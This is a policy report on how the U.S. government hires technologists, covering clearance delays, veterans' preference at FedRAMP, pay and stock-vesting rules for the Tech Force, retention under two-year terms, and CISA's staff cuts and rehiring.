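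### Investigations and clearances

A new employee can often start once early checks such as fingerprints raise no concerns, while the full background investigation continues for months. The employee can't work on classified material until they have at least an interim security clearance.

According to the Agriculture Department (USDA), fellows joining its digital service usually complete forms and give fingerprints, receive an interim clearance, get a formal offer, and only then agree on a start date. The department warns that this can take several weeks. Because the steps come one after another, a delay in any of them postpones the first day. Recruits with jobs elsewhere usually wait for the formal offer before resigning, and their notice period adds more time.

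According to Go Government's guide for applicants, *Background Checks and Security Clearances for Federal Jobs*, most final clearance decisions take less than 90 days. The Institute for Law & AI is less optimistic, giving a range of two to six months or more, which allows for complicated cases.

Investigations can take less time. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some political appointees have received clearances in weeks or even days. It also cites *Unit X*, a 2024 book by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff about the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The book reports that waits fell from months to days when staff knew that the head of the agency or the White House cared about a case. If a case can move that quickly, it probably sits untouched for much of an ordinary wait. But giving one applicant priority works partly by delaying others. Agencies promised Kupor to process fellows'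 clearances as efficiently as possible, which would be harder for 1,000 people than for a few.

Clearance delays in the Tech Force depend on where fellows are placed. Many civilian modernisation jobs require no clearance, but the Pentagon's War Force track accepts only people who are eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. If the Pentagon takes a growing share of recruits, the average wait will probably lengthen. The same queue also delays other recruits, including about 250 people at CISA.

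### Equipment, access and a project

A fellow counts as onboarded on the first day of work but may not be able to do much yet. New employees need identity cards, laptops and accounts on the systems they were hired to fix, and someone has to arrange these. Kupor's June list of obstacles included "onboarding capacity".

Fellows also need a project. A former Homeland Security engineer warned in FedScoop that an agency could spend six months, a quarter of a two-year term, working out what a fellow should do. The engineer added that permanent staff have little incentive to train people who will soon leave, so staff need to know in advance which project the fellows are joining and why it matters to them. The engineer wanted OPM to start vetting projects before the fellows arrived and to reject those that need full teams for many years, even when a cabinet secretary likes them.

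Unlike the earlier delays, these reduce the time a recruit has to do the job, because two months without a login count toward the term. An agency may lose a recruit during a two-month wait for a start date, but one who does start still has a full term to serve.

### Veterans' preference and the FedRAMP case

Veterans' preference can hold up technical hiring before any offer goes out. One example is FedRAMP, the General Services Administration (GSA) programme that sets security standards for cloud services used by federal agencies. In January 2026 its director, Pete Waterman, announced a FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service with 15 employees on two-year terms. He wanted to combine career staff, people on loan from other agencies and industry experts. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP began taking applications for the first four posts, all lead cloud security engineers, on 4 May.

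Waterman's team wrote the job analysis and expected to see the applicants with the most relevant experience, but the human resources office at first considered only veterans. Waterman apologised to the other applicants in a LinkedIn post on 9 July, quoted in MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Placed on Administrative Leave*. He called the preference "brutally unfair when taken to the extreme of blocking any consideration of non-veterans". He said even the Tech Force had not let his office look at other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans. Two months after opening applications, FedRAMP had decided to make one offer and was still interviewing for the other posts.

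On 23 July Waterman told an industry conference that the hiring had "run into some glitches". The new service had gained its first rotational employee a week earlier, but that person was on loan from another agency for four to six months, to learn FedRAMP's methods and bring them back to that agency.

GSA put Waterman on administrative leave on 31 July. Edward Forst, who heads GSA, said it had "zero tolerance for comments that disparage or disrespect America's veterans". Waterman had been in line to become acting head of GSA's technology arm at the end of August, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments*. *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026) reported that he was due back at work in the last week of that month. GSA did not respond to a request for comment on his return. The episode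 gave other managers a reason to keep quiet about what slows their own hiring.

The law gives veterans priority in jobs like these, including temporary posts, according to OPM's *Vet Guide for HR Professionals*, but it does not require an office to leave other applications unread. Abigail Haddad, a former AI engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, argued in FedScoop's *Cash out veterans’ preference in federal hiring, honor their debt* that GSA's personnel staff almost certainly did not have to do so. She said they could have used direct-hire authority, which is exempt from the preference, but chose another special authority that is not. In her view, the personnel office's excessive caution did at least as much harm as the rule.

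Waterman's complaint about the Tech Force raises a different problem. If a list treats everyone who passed the test as equal, veterans' preference puts a veteran who barely passed ahead of the strongest non-veteran. This matters less when the pass mark is high, because a manager who has to start with the veterans still gets a good engineer. When the pass mark is low, the manager may have to make several offers before reaching the person best suited to the job.

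Supporters of veterans' preference point to its purpose, which OPM describes as making up for civilian earnings and experience that people can lose through military service, and recognising a special obligation to disabled veterans. Supporters can also argue that the rule is compatible with careful selection. Mattingley helped run a programme that assessed applicants' skills first and applied the preference afterwards, so managers chose among veterans and non-veterans who were all qualified. In the Nextgov/FCW article, she said that agencies already have this flexibility but that many habitually apply the preference at the start.

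Haddad accepts that the country owes veterans something and proposes to pay it in cash. The government would commission a study to put a price on the preference, then give that amount to all the veterans who lose it, as a payment on leaving the military, a larger education benefit or help with training. She gives several reasons:

- **Few veterans benefit.** By her estimate, between a fifth and a quarter of veterans ever hold a federal job, and many of them would have got it without the preference.
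- **Its value depends on unrelated decisions.** Federal agencies hired about 54,000 veterans in 2024 but only about 21,000 in 2025, under the hiring freeze.
- **People value money now far more than a distant benefit.** In the 1990s, departing service members could choose between a lump sum and an annuity. Most took the lump sum, and more than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel acted as if they discounted future money by at least 18% a year. At that rate, a dollar due in 20 years is worth less than four cents today.

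The evidence on discounting is strong but indirect, because it concerns pensions, not job preferences. A veteran who wants a federal career might value the preference far more than an average payment. Haddad also cites figures showing that veterans made up half of competitive hires but only 22% of direct hires between 2014 and 2018. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of the preference, because agencies use direct hire for different jobs, many in fields where fewer applicants are veterans.

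Haddad's plan is even harder politically, because Congress would have to fund a benefit that now appears in no budget and explain to veterans' groups why it was taking away a legal right. Haddad recognises this, and thinks the preference survives partly because nobody can see the burden it imposes. Her plan would also do little for FedRAMP soon, whereas using direct hire or reading all the applications would have helped within weeks.

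### What would shorten the wait

Interim clearances can save the most time for recruits who need access to classified information. A hiring office that requests one can get it within a few weeks of receiving a complete file, according to Go Government, while a final clearance can take months. The main risk is that someone might handle classified material and later fail the full investigation. To overcome agencies' caution, the Institute for Law & AI recommends that leaders tell staff they will back them for using interim clearances. That advice makes sense because an official who grants an interim clearance to the wrong person can expect blame, while few people notice when an engineer gives up waiting. But HUD's delays in the spring came before the background checks, so interim clearances could not have prevented them.

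The institute's proposed matching system, modeled on the one for medical residents, would keep agencies from interviewing people who have already accepted offers elsewhere and give lesser-known agencies a better chance of hiring.

In the spring, however, competition for the same people was not the main problem. OPM had 911 candidates on its lists on 2 June, and agencies had hired about 200 people by a few days earlier. Even if all those hires were still on the lists, about 700 candidates had not accepted an offer. A matching system would help them mainly because agencies would have to commit posts in advance, as hospitals do. FAS proposes that agencies commit funded posts before a competition opens, which would achieve the same thing without matching, and that OPM hold agencies publicly to their forecasts. These measures would be simpler to introduce than a matching system and would deal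 more directly with agencies that ask for candidates and then fail to hire them.

Dedicated money from Congress would make such commitments easier, because an office could take a fellow without giving up another hire. The Institute for Law & AI wants that money to cover salaries, project budgets and the cost of hiring and clearing recruits. Funding for hiring and clearance matters most for speed, because if Congress paid only for salaries, Zimmer's personnel office would have more recruits to process but no additional staff. Kupor's reserved posts are the cheaper alternative, and agencies' quarterly reports to OPM should show during 2027 whether offices keep them for technologists.

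Subject experts could save time at the selection stage. FAS recommends having engineers review engineering applicants' résumés and run the interviews or coding tests, while human resources staff make sure the process follows the rules. Managers are more likely to trust a list that people in their own field helped to build, and so less likely to screen everyone again. The Tech Force already does much of this, with an outside technical test and a panel drawn from several agencies. But agencies still hold their own interviews, and Kupor lists a shortage of interviewers among the obstacles.

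The method depends on staff whom some agencies have lost. An IRS research group lost 63 employees in 2025 who had spent at least some of their time on AI, according to a GAO report cited by MeriTalk. The agencies that most need technologists may therefore have the fewest people able to select them. Sharing experts between agencies would help, and a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would make hiring teams better able to assess AI talent.

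Expert assessors cannot shorten the wait after selection, when human resources and security staff handle the file. Mattingley argues that changing the law will make little difference unless agencies also rebuild their human resources offices, because those offices decide how to apply the rules. The FedRAMP case supports her argument, since GSA had a faster legal route available and did not use it. Rebuilding those offices is also slow, and the people who would do the work must be hired through the same process.

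## Pay, company stock and two-year terms

Even if agencies speed up their paperwork, they can still lose candidates who find the pay too low or the job too short. The Tech Force pays young engineers far more than earlier programmes did. Digital Corps fellows in Washington start at GS-9 on $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW, while Tech Force fellows start at GS-14 and earn $150,000 to $200,000. Tech Force fellows also get health insurance, a retirement plan and paid leave, and can earn performance awards, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances.

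### The ceiling on federal pay

The law caps salaries on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, at a rate set for senior officials, which is $197,200 in 2026 according to OPM's *Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials*. The top of the advertised range is therefore slightly above the maximum salary for a fellow on that scale. A separate cap of about $250,000 limits nearly all the cash an employee receives in a year, including bonuses and recruitment incentives. Someone at the salary cap can therefore receive about $50,000 in extra payments if the agency can fund them.

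High starting pay leaves little room for raises. A Digital Corps fellow's salary can more than double before it reaches the cap, but the salary of a Tech Force fellow hired at $180,000 can rise by no more than 10%. High starting pay may also cause resentment. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that the effect on morale was an open question, since fellows may sit beside colleagues who took many years to reach the same grade. Kupor said that many fellows would work in teams made up entirely of Tech Force recruits. That may reduce resentment, but it also gives fellows fewer chances to learn from permanent staff.

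Agencies can pay above the normal scale for a few posts. One way is critical pay, which allows higher salaries for jobs that require exceptional expertise. OPM has promoted it in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told OPM to use "special hiring and pay authorities" to hire AI specialists faster, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*.

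Mahmood (2026) argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that pay caps, slow hiring and rules requiring officials to sell investments make the government uncompetitive as an employer. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to create a separate hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time Tech Force Reserve. Exceptions like these could help an AI testing centre hire a few specialists, but would do little for a programme of 1,000 people paid from ordinary budgets.

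### Leave from a company while the stock vests

Comparing salaries alone understates the pay gap between government and industry, because technology companies pay much of their compensation in stock. They usually award restricted stock units, which are promised shares that "vest", or are handed over in instalments, while the person remains an employee. Someone who resigns normally loses any shares that have not yet vested.

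In a hypothetical example, an engineering manager earns a salary of $250,000 and holds a $600,000 stock grant that vests in equal quarterly instalments over three years, or $200,000 a year. The government offers a salary of $180,000.

| | Stays at the company | Joins government, loses the stock | Joins government, stock keeps vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary for the year | $250,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
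| Stock vesting that year | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total | $450,000 | $180,000 | $380,000 |
| Loss from moving | – | 60% | 16% |

Comparing salaries would show a 28% cut. A recent graduate with no stock faces no such loss, so the stock rules matter mainly for the managers on loan from partner companies. These managers take unpaid leave for one or two years and formally remain company employees.

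That arrangement raised a legal problem because Section 209 of the federal criminal code bars outside parties from paying government employees for their government work. Both the employee and the payer can face fines or prison. OPM asked the Justice Department whether vesting stock counted as such a payment. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that it generally does not.

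The office asks whether there is "an intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government job. It weighs six factors:

- how much business the company does with the agency;
- whether the employee can influence the agency on the company's behalf;
- whether the company states that it intends to pay for government service;
- whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
- whether people outside government get the same payment;
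- whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

OPM asked the lawyers to consider a hypothetical employee who received a stock grant in December 2024, before any talk of the Tech Force, and started a 12-month government job in January 2026. The only condition for vesting was continued employment. The lawyers reasoned that the employee had already earned the stock, and that the company was merely counting the year in government as a year of service. The shares would also vest during parental leave.

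The approval has conditions. Companies should make discretionary stock awards before they decide whom to nominate, because a generous award close to a nomination could look like payment for joining the government. A new grant during government service could also break the law. Companies must not give staff on government leave better benefits than staff on comparable leave, and the lawyers doubted whether a company could offer 13 months of health insurance only to staff on government leave. A manager who normally receives new stock at regular intervals therefore still gives up some pay, and more the longer they stay in government.

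The lawyers' assumptions do not fit the managers well. The lawyers assumed that the typical recruit would be "young, relatively inexperienced" and on a standard pay package, and would work on technical projects at GS-14 without making policy. But *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that OPM would probably use the ruling mainly for the 100 or more managers. Managers are more likely to have received discretionary awards, and they will lead teams that work close to the top of an agency.

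OPM also asked the lawyers to assume a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers. The lawyers warned that their answer could change if federal contracts made up a large part of the company's revenue, and they did not consider start-ups. Anduril, a partner company, mainly sells weapons and surveillance systems to governments. The ruling is general, so ethics officials still have to examine each person's stock, employer and assignment.

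### Who oversees the company

Apart from the ruling on who may pay a borrowed manager, the conflict-of-interest statute, section 208, limits what the manager may work on. OPM told the lawyers to assume that recruits would recuse themselves from "any matter affecting their origin company". Much of the legal reasoning depends on that assumption, because an employee who takes no part in those matters has little chance to favour the company.

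Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he doubted recusal would be easy. He said that advising an agency on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in the Bush administration. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer.

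Painter's doubt is well founded, because technical decisions often affect several suppliers at once. A manager on leave from Microsoft could help design a system that runs best on Microsoft's cloud without ever seeing a Microsoft contract. If the agency interprets recusal broadly, the manager has little to do in a department that depends on the company's products, but a narrow interpretation lets the manager influence the next purchase without signing anything.

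The stock makes the problem worse. Companies award it partly to keep people for the long term, so it gives the manager a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company and go back. That same long-term purpose helped persuade the lawyers that the stock was not payment for government work.

Supporters reply that experienced people will not come if they cannot keep their stock. In Kupor (2026), *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, the OPM director calls the question an "existential challenge" and says that nearly anyone worth recruiting from industry has substantial unvested pay. He writes that forfeiting it would be "unworkable" and restructuring it complex. The example above supports him, since few managers would accept a 60% cut when they could keep their current jobs.

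Permission to keep their stock has not brought managers in quickly, though. The Justice Department gave OPM its answer orally on 4 February 2026, but Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that only three or four managers were being onboarded in late May. Hennecken told FedScoop that the next step for the 15 or so then in the pipeline was to match them with agencies. Recusal probably makes matching harder, because each manager needs a project that does not involve their employer. If only those 15 arrived for a cohort of 1,000, each would lead about 67 fellows, compared with ten under the original plan.

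Companies could reduce the conflict by letting a manager's stock vest before the manager starts, so that the manager could sell it. The Justice Department's lawyers once approved early vesting for a federal employee whose company had made similar arrangements for other people. But early vesting gives the manager less reason to return, so a company may refuse to lend its best people on those terms.

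The stricter approach makes most sense for AI testing. Recusal would have to cover more than the employer's own models, because a bad result for a rival might raise the value of the tester's shares. That would rule out much of the work, since only a few companies build frontier models. The government has already removed one AI testing director who had ties to industry. For permanent testing posts, it is better to require people to leave the company and sell their stock, and to use special pay authorities to make up part of the loss.

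The dispute also involves OPM's director. In August 2026, CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor's finances. He had reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of stock in Robinhood, a trading platform and Tech Force partner. The complaint is an allegation, and whether Kupor broke any rule depends on what he did for the company as an official. But it will make it harder for him to assure agencies that recruits' conflicts are under control.

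### How many people two-year terms can supply

Little's law, which gave the recruits' waiting time, also gives the number of fellows at work in the long run:

people at work = recruits per year × average years of service

With two-year terms and the planned 1,000 recruits a year, the programme can have at most 2,000 people at work, about 12% of the net loss of 16,700 federal IT staff. It can reach that number only after two full years of recruiting at the planned rate, and only if nobody leaves early. If one fellow in five left after the first year, the number would fall to 1,800.

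To replace the whole loss with people on two-year terms, the government would have to recruit 8,350 a year, more than eight times the target. Keeping people longer is easier, and the table shows the long-run effect of doing so with recruitment fixed at 1,000 a year. Its last row assumes that 87% of fellows take permanent jobs, the share the Digital Corps achieved in 2026, and that they stay eight more years.

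| What fellows do after two years | Average service | People at work | Share of net IT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leave | 2 years | 2,000 | 12% |
| Half serve two more years | 3 years | 3,000 | 18% |
| All serve two more years | 4 years | 4,000 | 24% |
| 87% stay eight more years | 9 years | 9,000 | 54% |

Reaching the headcount in the last row would take ten years, and agencies would need funding for all those posts. Headcount is a rough measure, because some of the lost jobs may not need refilling and a strong engineer can do more than an average one. But the table shows that retention affects the size of the workforce more than any plausible increase in recruitment.

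The government also loses knowledge when terms are short. If intake is steady, half the fellows are new each year, and none stays for the whole of a three-year project. The people who maintain a system then have to work out why someone else built it that way. Turnover is a problem for AI testing too, because a tester who examined a developer's last two models is better placed to notice what has changed in the third.

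### The case for short terms

Kupor defends the two-year term as a more persuasive offer to young people than stability. He told a House subcommittee that they think about their careers in "small increments", according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work*.

Representative Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, replied at the hearing that the administration had itself undermined stability. He cited a remark by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected". Survey evidence does not fully support either side. In a 2025 survey of more than 23,000 young workers worldwide by Deloitte, a consulting firm, stability was among the top three career goals. But only 14% put it first, and many of those who frequently changed jobs did so to find stability. The survey does not show what applicants for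 government jobs want.

Short terms suit some of the work. Dawn Zimmer of the Energy Department said her needs were shifting and she might want one skill for a year or two and then a different one, according to FedScoop. Amy Gleason, who runs the U.S. DOGE Service, also favors limits. Her staff serve two years and can usually renew for two more. After four years, she said at a conference in June, "you're not really coming in with that private-sector perspective anymore", according to Federal News Network.

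Gleason's argument works for a team whose job is to bring in industry practices. It is weaker for people who run a payment system or test AI models, because knowing the government's own systems and past results matters more each year in those jobs.

Temporary staff are also easier to remove. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings in experienced technologists for one-year tours, lost people when the administration dismissed probationary and short-term workers in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. It has since restarted with 17 fellows at ten agencies, including three fellows at CISA. Candidates who know this history may be wary of even a two-year promise.

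### What happened to earlier fellows

The Digital Corps shows that young technologists will stay when a programme is designed to keep them. Its first cohort, in 2022, had 40 fellows. GSA, which runs the programme, reported that 97% remained for the full two years, and MeriTalk reported that 95% of the graduates planned to take career posts. Kuang (2026) reports in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that 87% of the 2026 class of 71, or about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government roles.

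Kuang directs the programme, and these figures describe graduates when they finished. The first cohort stated its plans in 2024, before the mass departures, and may not have carried them all out. The 2026 class served through the cuts, and most of its members still stayed.

The Digital Corps can have a large effect on a small office. GSA's head, Edward Forst, said that most of the team at FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, had some connection to the Corps. Three of the 2026 graduates redesigned FedRAMP's website. Another was the only front-end engineer on the project to modernise PubMed Central, a medical research library with millions of daily users.

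The Tech Force should not expect the same rate. Nextgov/FCW notes that the Digital Corps was meant to lead young people into permanent jobs, whereas Tech Force fellows are not necessarily expected to stay, and the Tech Force's partner companies promise to help them move to industry. Digital Corps fellows can also rise through the middle grades, where agencies have more vacancies. A Tech Force fellow who wants to stay at the same pay needs a permanent GS-14 post and may have to compete for it against people with ten or 15 years' experience.

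### Renewals and rights for alumni

Renewing a fellow's term is the simplest way to keep them, since the Tech Force's hiring authority allows appointments of up to four years. The agency avoids new interviews, offers and background checks. But renewal only postpones the departure, and a fellow who is unsure of a permanent job may start looking elsewhere in the third year.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends giving fellows who complete the programme non-competitive eligibility. An agency can appoint a qualified person with this status to a competitive-service job without opening the job to the public. The White House could grant it by executive order, as it has for alumni of the Peace Corps and other programmes. The status usually lasts one to three years, and the institute prefers three, which would let a fellow work in industry before returning to government.

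This reform would cost little and remove one of the slowest steps for people the government has already tested, cleared and trained. However, it would not create vacancies or raise the salary cap. It would also give fellows an advantage over other applicants, including engineers who lost federal jobs in 2025 and got no priority for Tech Force posts.

*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a new House bill whose sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

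### Exchanges and the revolving door

OPM also wants to send civil servants to companies temporarily. Hennecken told FedScoop that some NASA staff had spent time at companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin, but to his knowledge only for a week or two. He thought longer stays would teach them more. The Defense Department already runs an exchange for cyber and IT staff, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed one for NASA.

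The Institute for Law & AI favours exchanges partly because Tech Force teams may be isolated from the rest of an agency. A permanent employee who spends a year at an AI company and comes back can pass on what they learned for much longer than a fellow can. But the agency loses that person for the year, which is hardest on offices that have just lost many technologists. The employee may also not return, or may come back inclined to favour the host company's products. Requiring the employee to serve for a set period afterwards and to stay out of decisions about the host company would address both problems.

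Conflict-of-interest concerns also arise when people leave government for good. FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump’s DHS* describes how Chris Granger, the deputy chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security, left to join the contractor CACI less than two months after a CACI subsidiary won a five-year, $983 million contract to support his office. CACI said that the contract and the hire were unconnected and that it had checked for conflicts before offering him the job. The ethics experts and lawyers FedScoop consulted did not call the move illegal.

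The Procurement Integrity Act bars officials who were involved in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the winner for a year. It will rarely affect junior Tech Force fellows. Borrowed managers are more exposed, because they return to a company that may want to sell to the agency they just left, and they know more about its plans and weaknesses than rival companies do. CREW says it is unclear what safeguards the Tech Force has for people who return to industry. OPM could begin by publishing each manager's employer, assignment and recusals. When the first manager was due to start in June 2026, OPM had not named their employer.

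## Cybersecurity staff: the cuts at CISA and the rehiring

CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The administration had encouraged them to leave, but in 2026 it began recruiting again while still asking Congress to cut the agency's budget.

### What CISA's staff do

Congress created CISA in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Bhakta (2026), in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*, lists its main duties as protecting federal networks, coordinating the response to cyberattacks and securing critical infrastructure such as power, water and banking. Some employees watch federal networks for intruders, while red teams stage mock attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Staff in ten regional offices work with states, utilities and companies.

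CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a security flaw, but most of its help to companies and states is voluntary. A water utility has to know whom to call, and trust that person enough to admit a weakness. When an experienced adviser leaves, a new recruit has to rebuild those relationships.

### How many people left

At the start of 2025 CISA had 3,732 posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. It had about 3,300 employees, so more than 400 posts were probably vacant. Its latest published headcount, for December 2025, is 2,389, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, which is about 900 people, or 28%, fewer. More left in early 2026 during a 76-day shutdown of DHS. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress about these departures in March but gave no number.

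Lawmakers and reporters usually say CISA lost a third of its staff. Some may be comparing the number of employees with the number of posts, since 2,389 people would fill only 64% of 3,732 posts. Early counts of departures also included people who had agreed to resign but were still on paid leave. In June 2025 a CISA employee told Federal News Network that about 1,000 colleagues had resigned or were on leave (*CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, 2025).

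Around 600 people took the department's second buyout offer, according to an internal memo that IBTimes UK cites. CISA also dismissed probationary employees, including members of its red teams, and DHS reportedly moved some staff to immigration enforcement. Nearly all the senior officials left.

A buyout open to most of the staff gives managers little control over who leaves, and the people with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that CISA lost the leaders of its work on ransomware, threat hunting and secure software. Those who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a scheme for warning organisations about ransomware, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Headcounts don't measure the expertise lost when someone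 like Stern leaves.

### The budget requests

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 would have removed 1,083 posts at CISA and left 2,649. By December 2025 the cuts had left the agency with 260 fewer employees than the administration had planned.

The fiscal year 2027 budget request would cut about 867 more posts and $385 million from CISA, according to MeriTalk. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the funding cut at around $700 million but gives about the same number of job cuts. The cuts would affect election security, workforce development, work with outside partners and critical infrastructure protection.

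ITPro dates that request to June 2026. The same month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House subcommittee that CISA needed about 600 more people, though it did not have to rehire everyone who had left, according to Mangalorean's *US to rebuild cyber agency amid rising threats*. The administration was therefore asking Congress to remove posts at CISA while the department that oversees it was trying to fill them.

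CISA could just about combine the plan to cut 867 posts with the plan to hire 600 people, because some posts are vacant. Cutting 867 from the 3,732 posts of early 2025 would leave 2,865. Adding 600 recruits to the 2,389 employees of December 2025 gives 2,989, about 120 too many, though departures since then might make up the difference. This calculation uses the most generous starting point, and the gap would be wider if CISA's budget had already shrunk before the 2027 cuts. In either case, the agency would have almost no room to grow after the hiring drive, and a recruit deciding whether to leave a secure job could reasonably wonder whether the cuts would take precedence over the hiring.

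### The rehiring

Andersen announced a plan in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people. By June the plan was to hire 329 "mission-critical" staff, and he expected to have made about 180 tentative offers by the end of that month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026).

Mullin had already put the need at roughly 600 people when Andersen gave that forecast on 9 June. At the House hearing on 25 June, Mullin repeated the estimate and said rebuilding would probably take 12 months, perhaps longer, starting once the Senate had confirmed a new director. He also said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". He was probably speaking loosely, because half-staffing would mean the agency needs around 4,800 people, far more than it had before the cuts, while 600 recruits would restore only about 90% of the January 2025 workforce.

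On 9 September, Andersen told reporters that about 250 CISA recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Some had probably held tentative offers since June, more than two months earlier. They counted as hired but could not help respond to that autumn's attacks.

According to MeriTalk, the White House said on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people in mission-critical roles, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, and had waived the limits on its hiring. Together the two numbers match Mullin's figure of 600. The waiver lets managers recruit faster, but the salaries still have to come from the budget that the administration wants to cut.

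The White House did not say how the new hires would affect the agency's size. Six days earlier, senators had heard at a hearing that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. If that figure was current, CISA had about 2,300 employees, and the first 200 recruits had not fully replaced the people who left after December. Another 400 would bring the total to about 2,700.

Staff also keep leaving while an agency hires. If, for illustration, 8% of a workforce of 2,400 left in an ordinary year, CISA would need about 190 recruits a year to stay the same size, nearly as many as it has added so far. At any realistic departure rate, 600 hires will add fewer than 600 people to the total.

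### An agency without a confirmed director

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly stepped down in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after waiting more than a year, ExecutiveGov reports. Deputy director Madhu Gottumukkala ran the agency until February 2026, when DHS reassigned him and Andersen took over.

Federal law generally limits acting officials to 210 days. At the start of November, with that limit approaching and no sign of a nominee, lawmakers and officials were pushing to keep Andersen in the job, according to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). Later that month, Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to the government.

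Mullin tied his 12-month hiring timetable to filling the director vacancy, so it will run into 2028 if the Senate confirms LoSapio early in 2027. Andersen started recruiting without waiting for a director, but a new director may want different people, and senior candidates usually like to know whom they will work for.

### What the agency stopped doing

The most detailed evidence on the effect of the cuts comes from GAO's *Chemical Security*, a report of 8 September 2026. CISA helps to protect about 45,000 sites that make, use or store hazardous chemicals. GAO counted the staff who directly support that work at the end of two fiscal years:

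| CISA division | Posts, 2024 | Active staff, 2024 | Posts, 2025 | Active staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure Security | 81 | 71 | 80 | 28 |
| Integrated Operations | 143 | 143 | 127 | 24 |
| Total | 224 | 214 | 207 | 52 |

Active staff fell by 76%, far more than in the agency as a whole. GAO's count excludes people on leave who were due to depart by the end of 2025, so it reflects how many were available to do the work. The number of posts fell by only 8%, so CISA still formally planned to do nearly all of this work but no longer had enough staff to do it.

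CISA told GAO that it had greatly reduced on-site security assessments, stopped sending former inspectors to support individual plants, and paused coordination with local and international partners. As of May 2026, it was also limiting penetration testing, in which staff try to break into a client's systems, and help for organisations responding to cyber incidents.

Chemical companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to ask for help. One described a fire that spread from an illegal campfire to a plant's perimeter fence. Its CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters, a hazardous-materials team, social services and the railway that owned the neighboring land. The company said that without that contact it would not have known whom to call. GAO interviewed representatives of a private-sector council, three associations and six companies, which is too few to represent the whole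 industry, but CISA officials described the same loss of services.

The staff cuts are only one cause of the decline. Until July 2023 a federal programme required about 3,200 high-risk plants to meet security standards and submit to inspections. Then its legal authority expired, so many inspectors lost their original purpose well before Trump returned to office. The 214 people still working there mostly provided voluntary help, which CISA had expanded to make up for the loss of the inspections. An administration looking for savings could fairly question the need for them, but the 2025 departures removed much of this substitute as well.

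GAO's only formal recommendation was that CISA find a voluntary way for chemical companies to check their workers against the terrorist watchlist. DHS rejected it, arguing that CISA no longer has the legal framework for such checks. The old programme had screened about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list.

States and cities have lost support too. CyberScoop reports that CISA effectively closed the division that coordinated with state and local governments, businesses and foreign partners. Two centres that share threat information with state and local governments lost federal funding, and CISA quickly cut its election security work. A former official told CyberScoop that several regions had lost the people who built relationships with local operators. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked CISA in June whether the cuts had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen.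 Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*).

Some of CyberScoop's sources have a stake in the matter. Two former officials who criticised the cuts have started a firm selling security assessments of the kind CISA has scaled back, which suggests that they expect organisations to pay for help that used to be free. Large companies can afford that more easily than a small town's water utility.

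CISA can still do some of this work. At the November hearing Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and quickly briefed the states, including hers. She raised the case because the 2027 budget request would cut the programme responsible.

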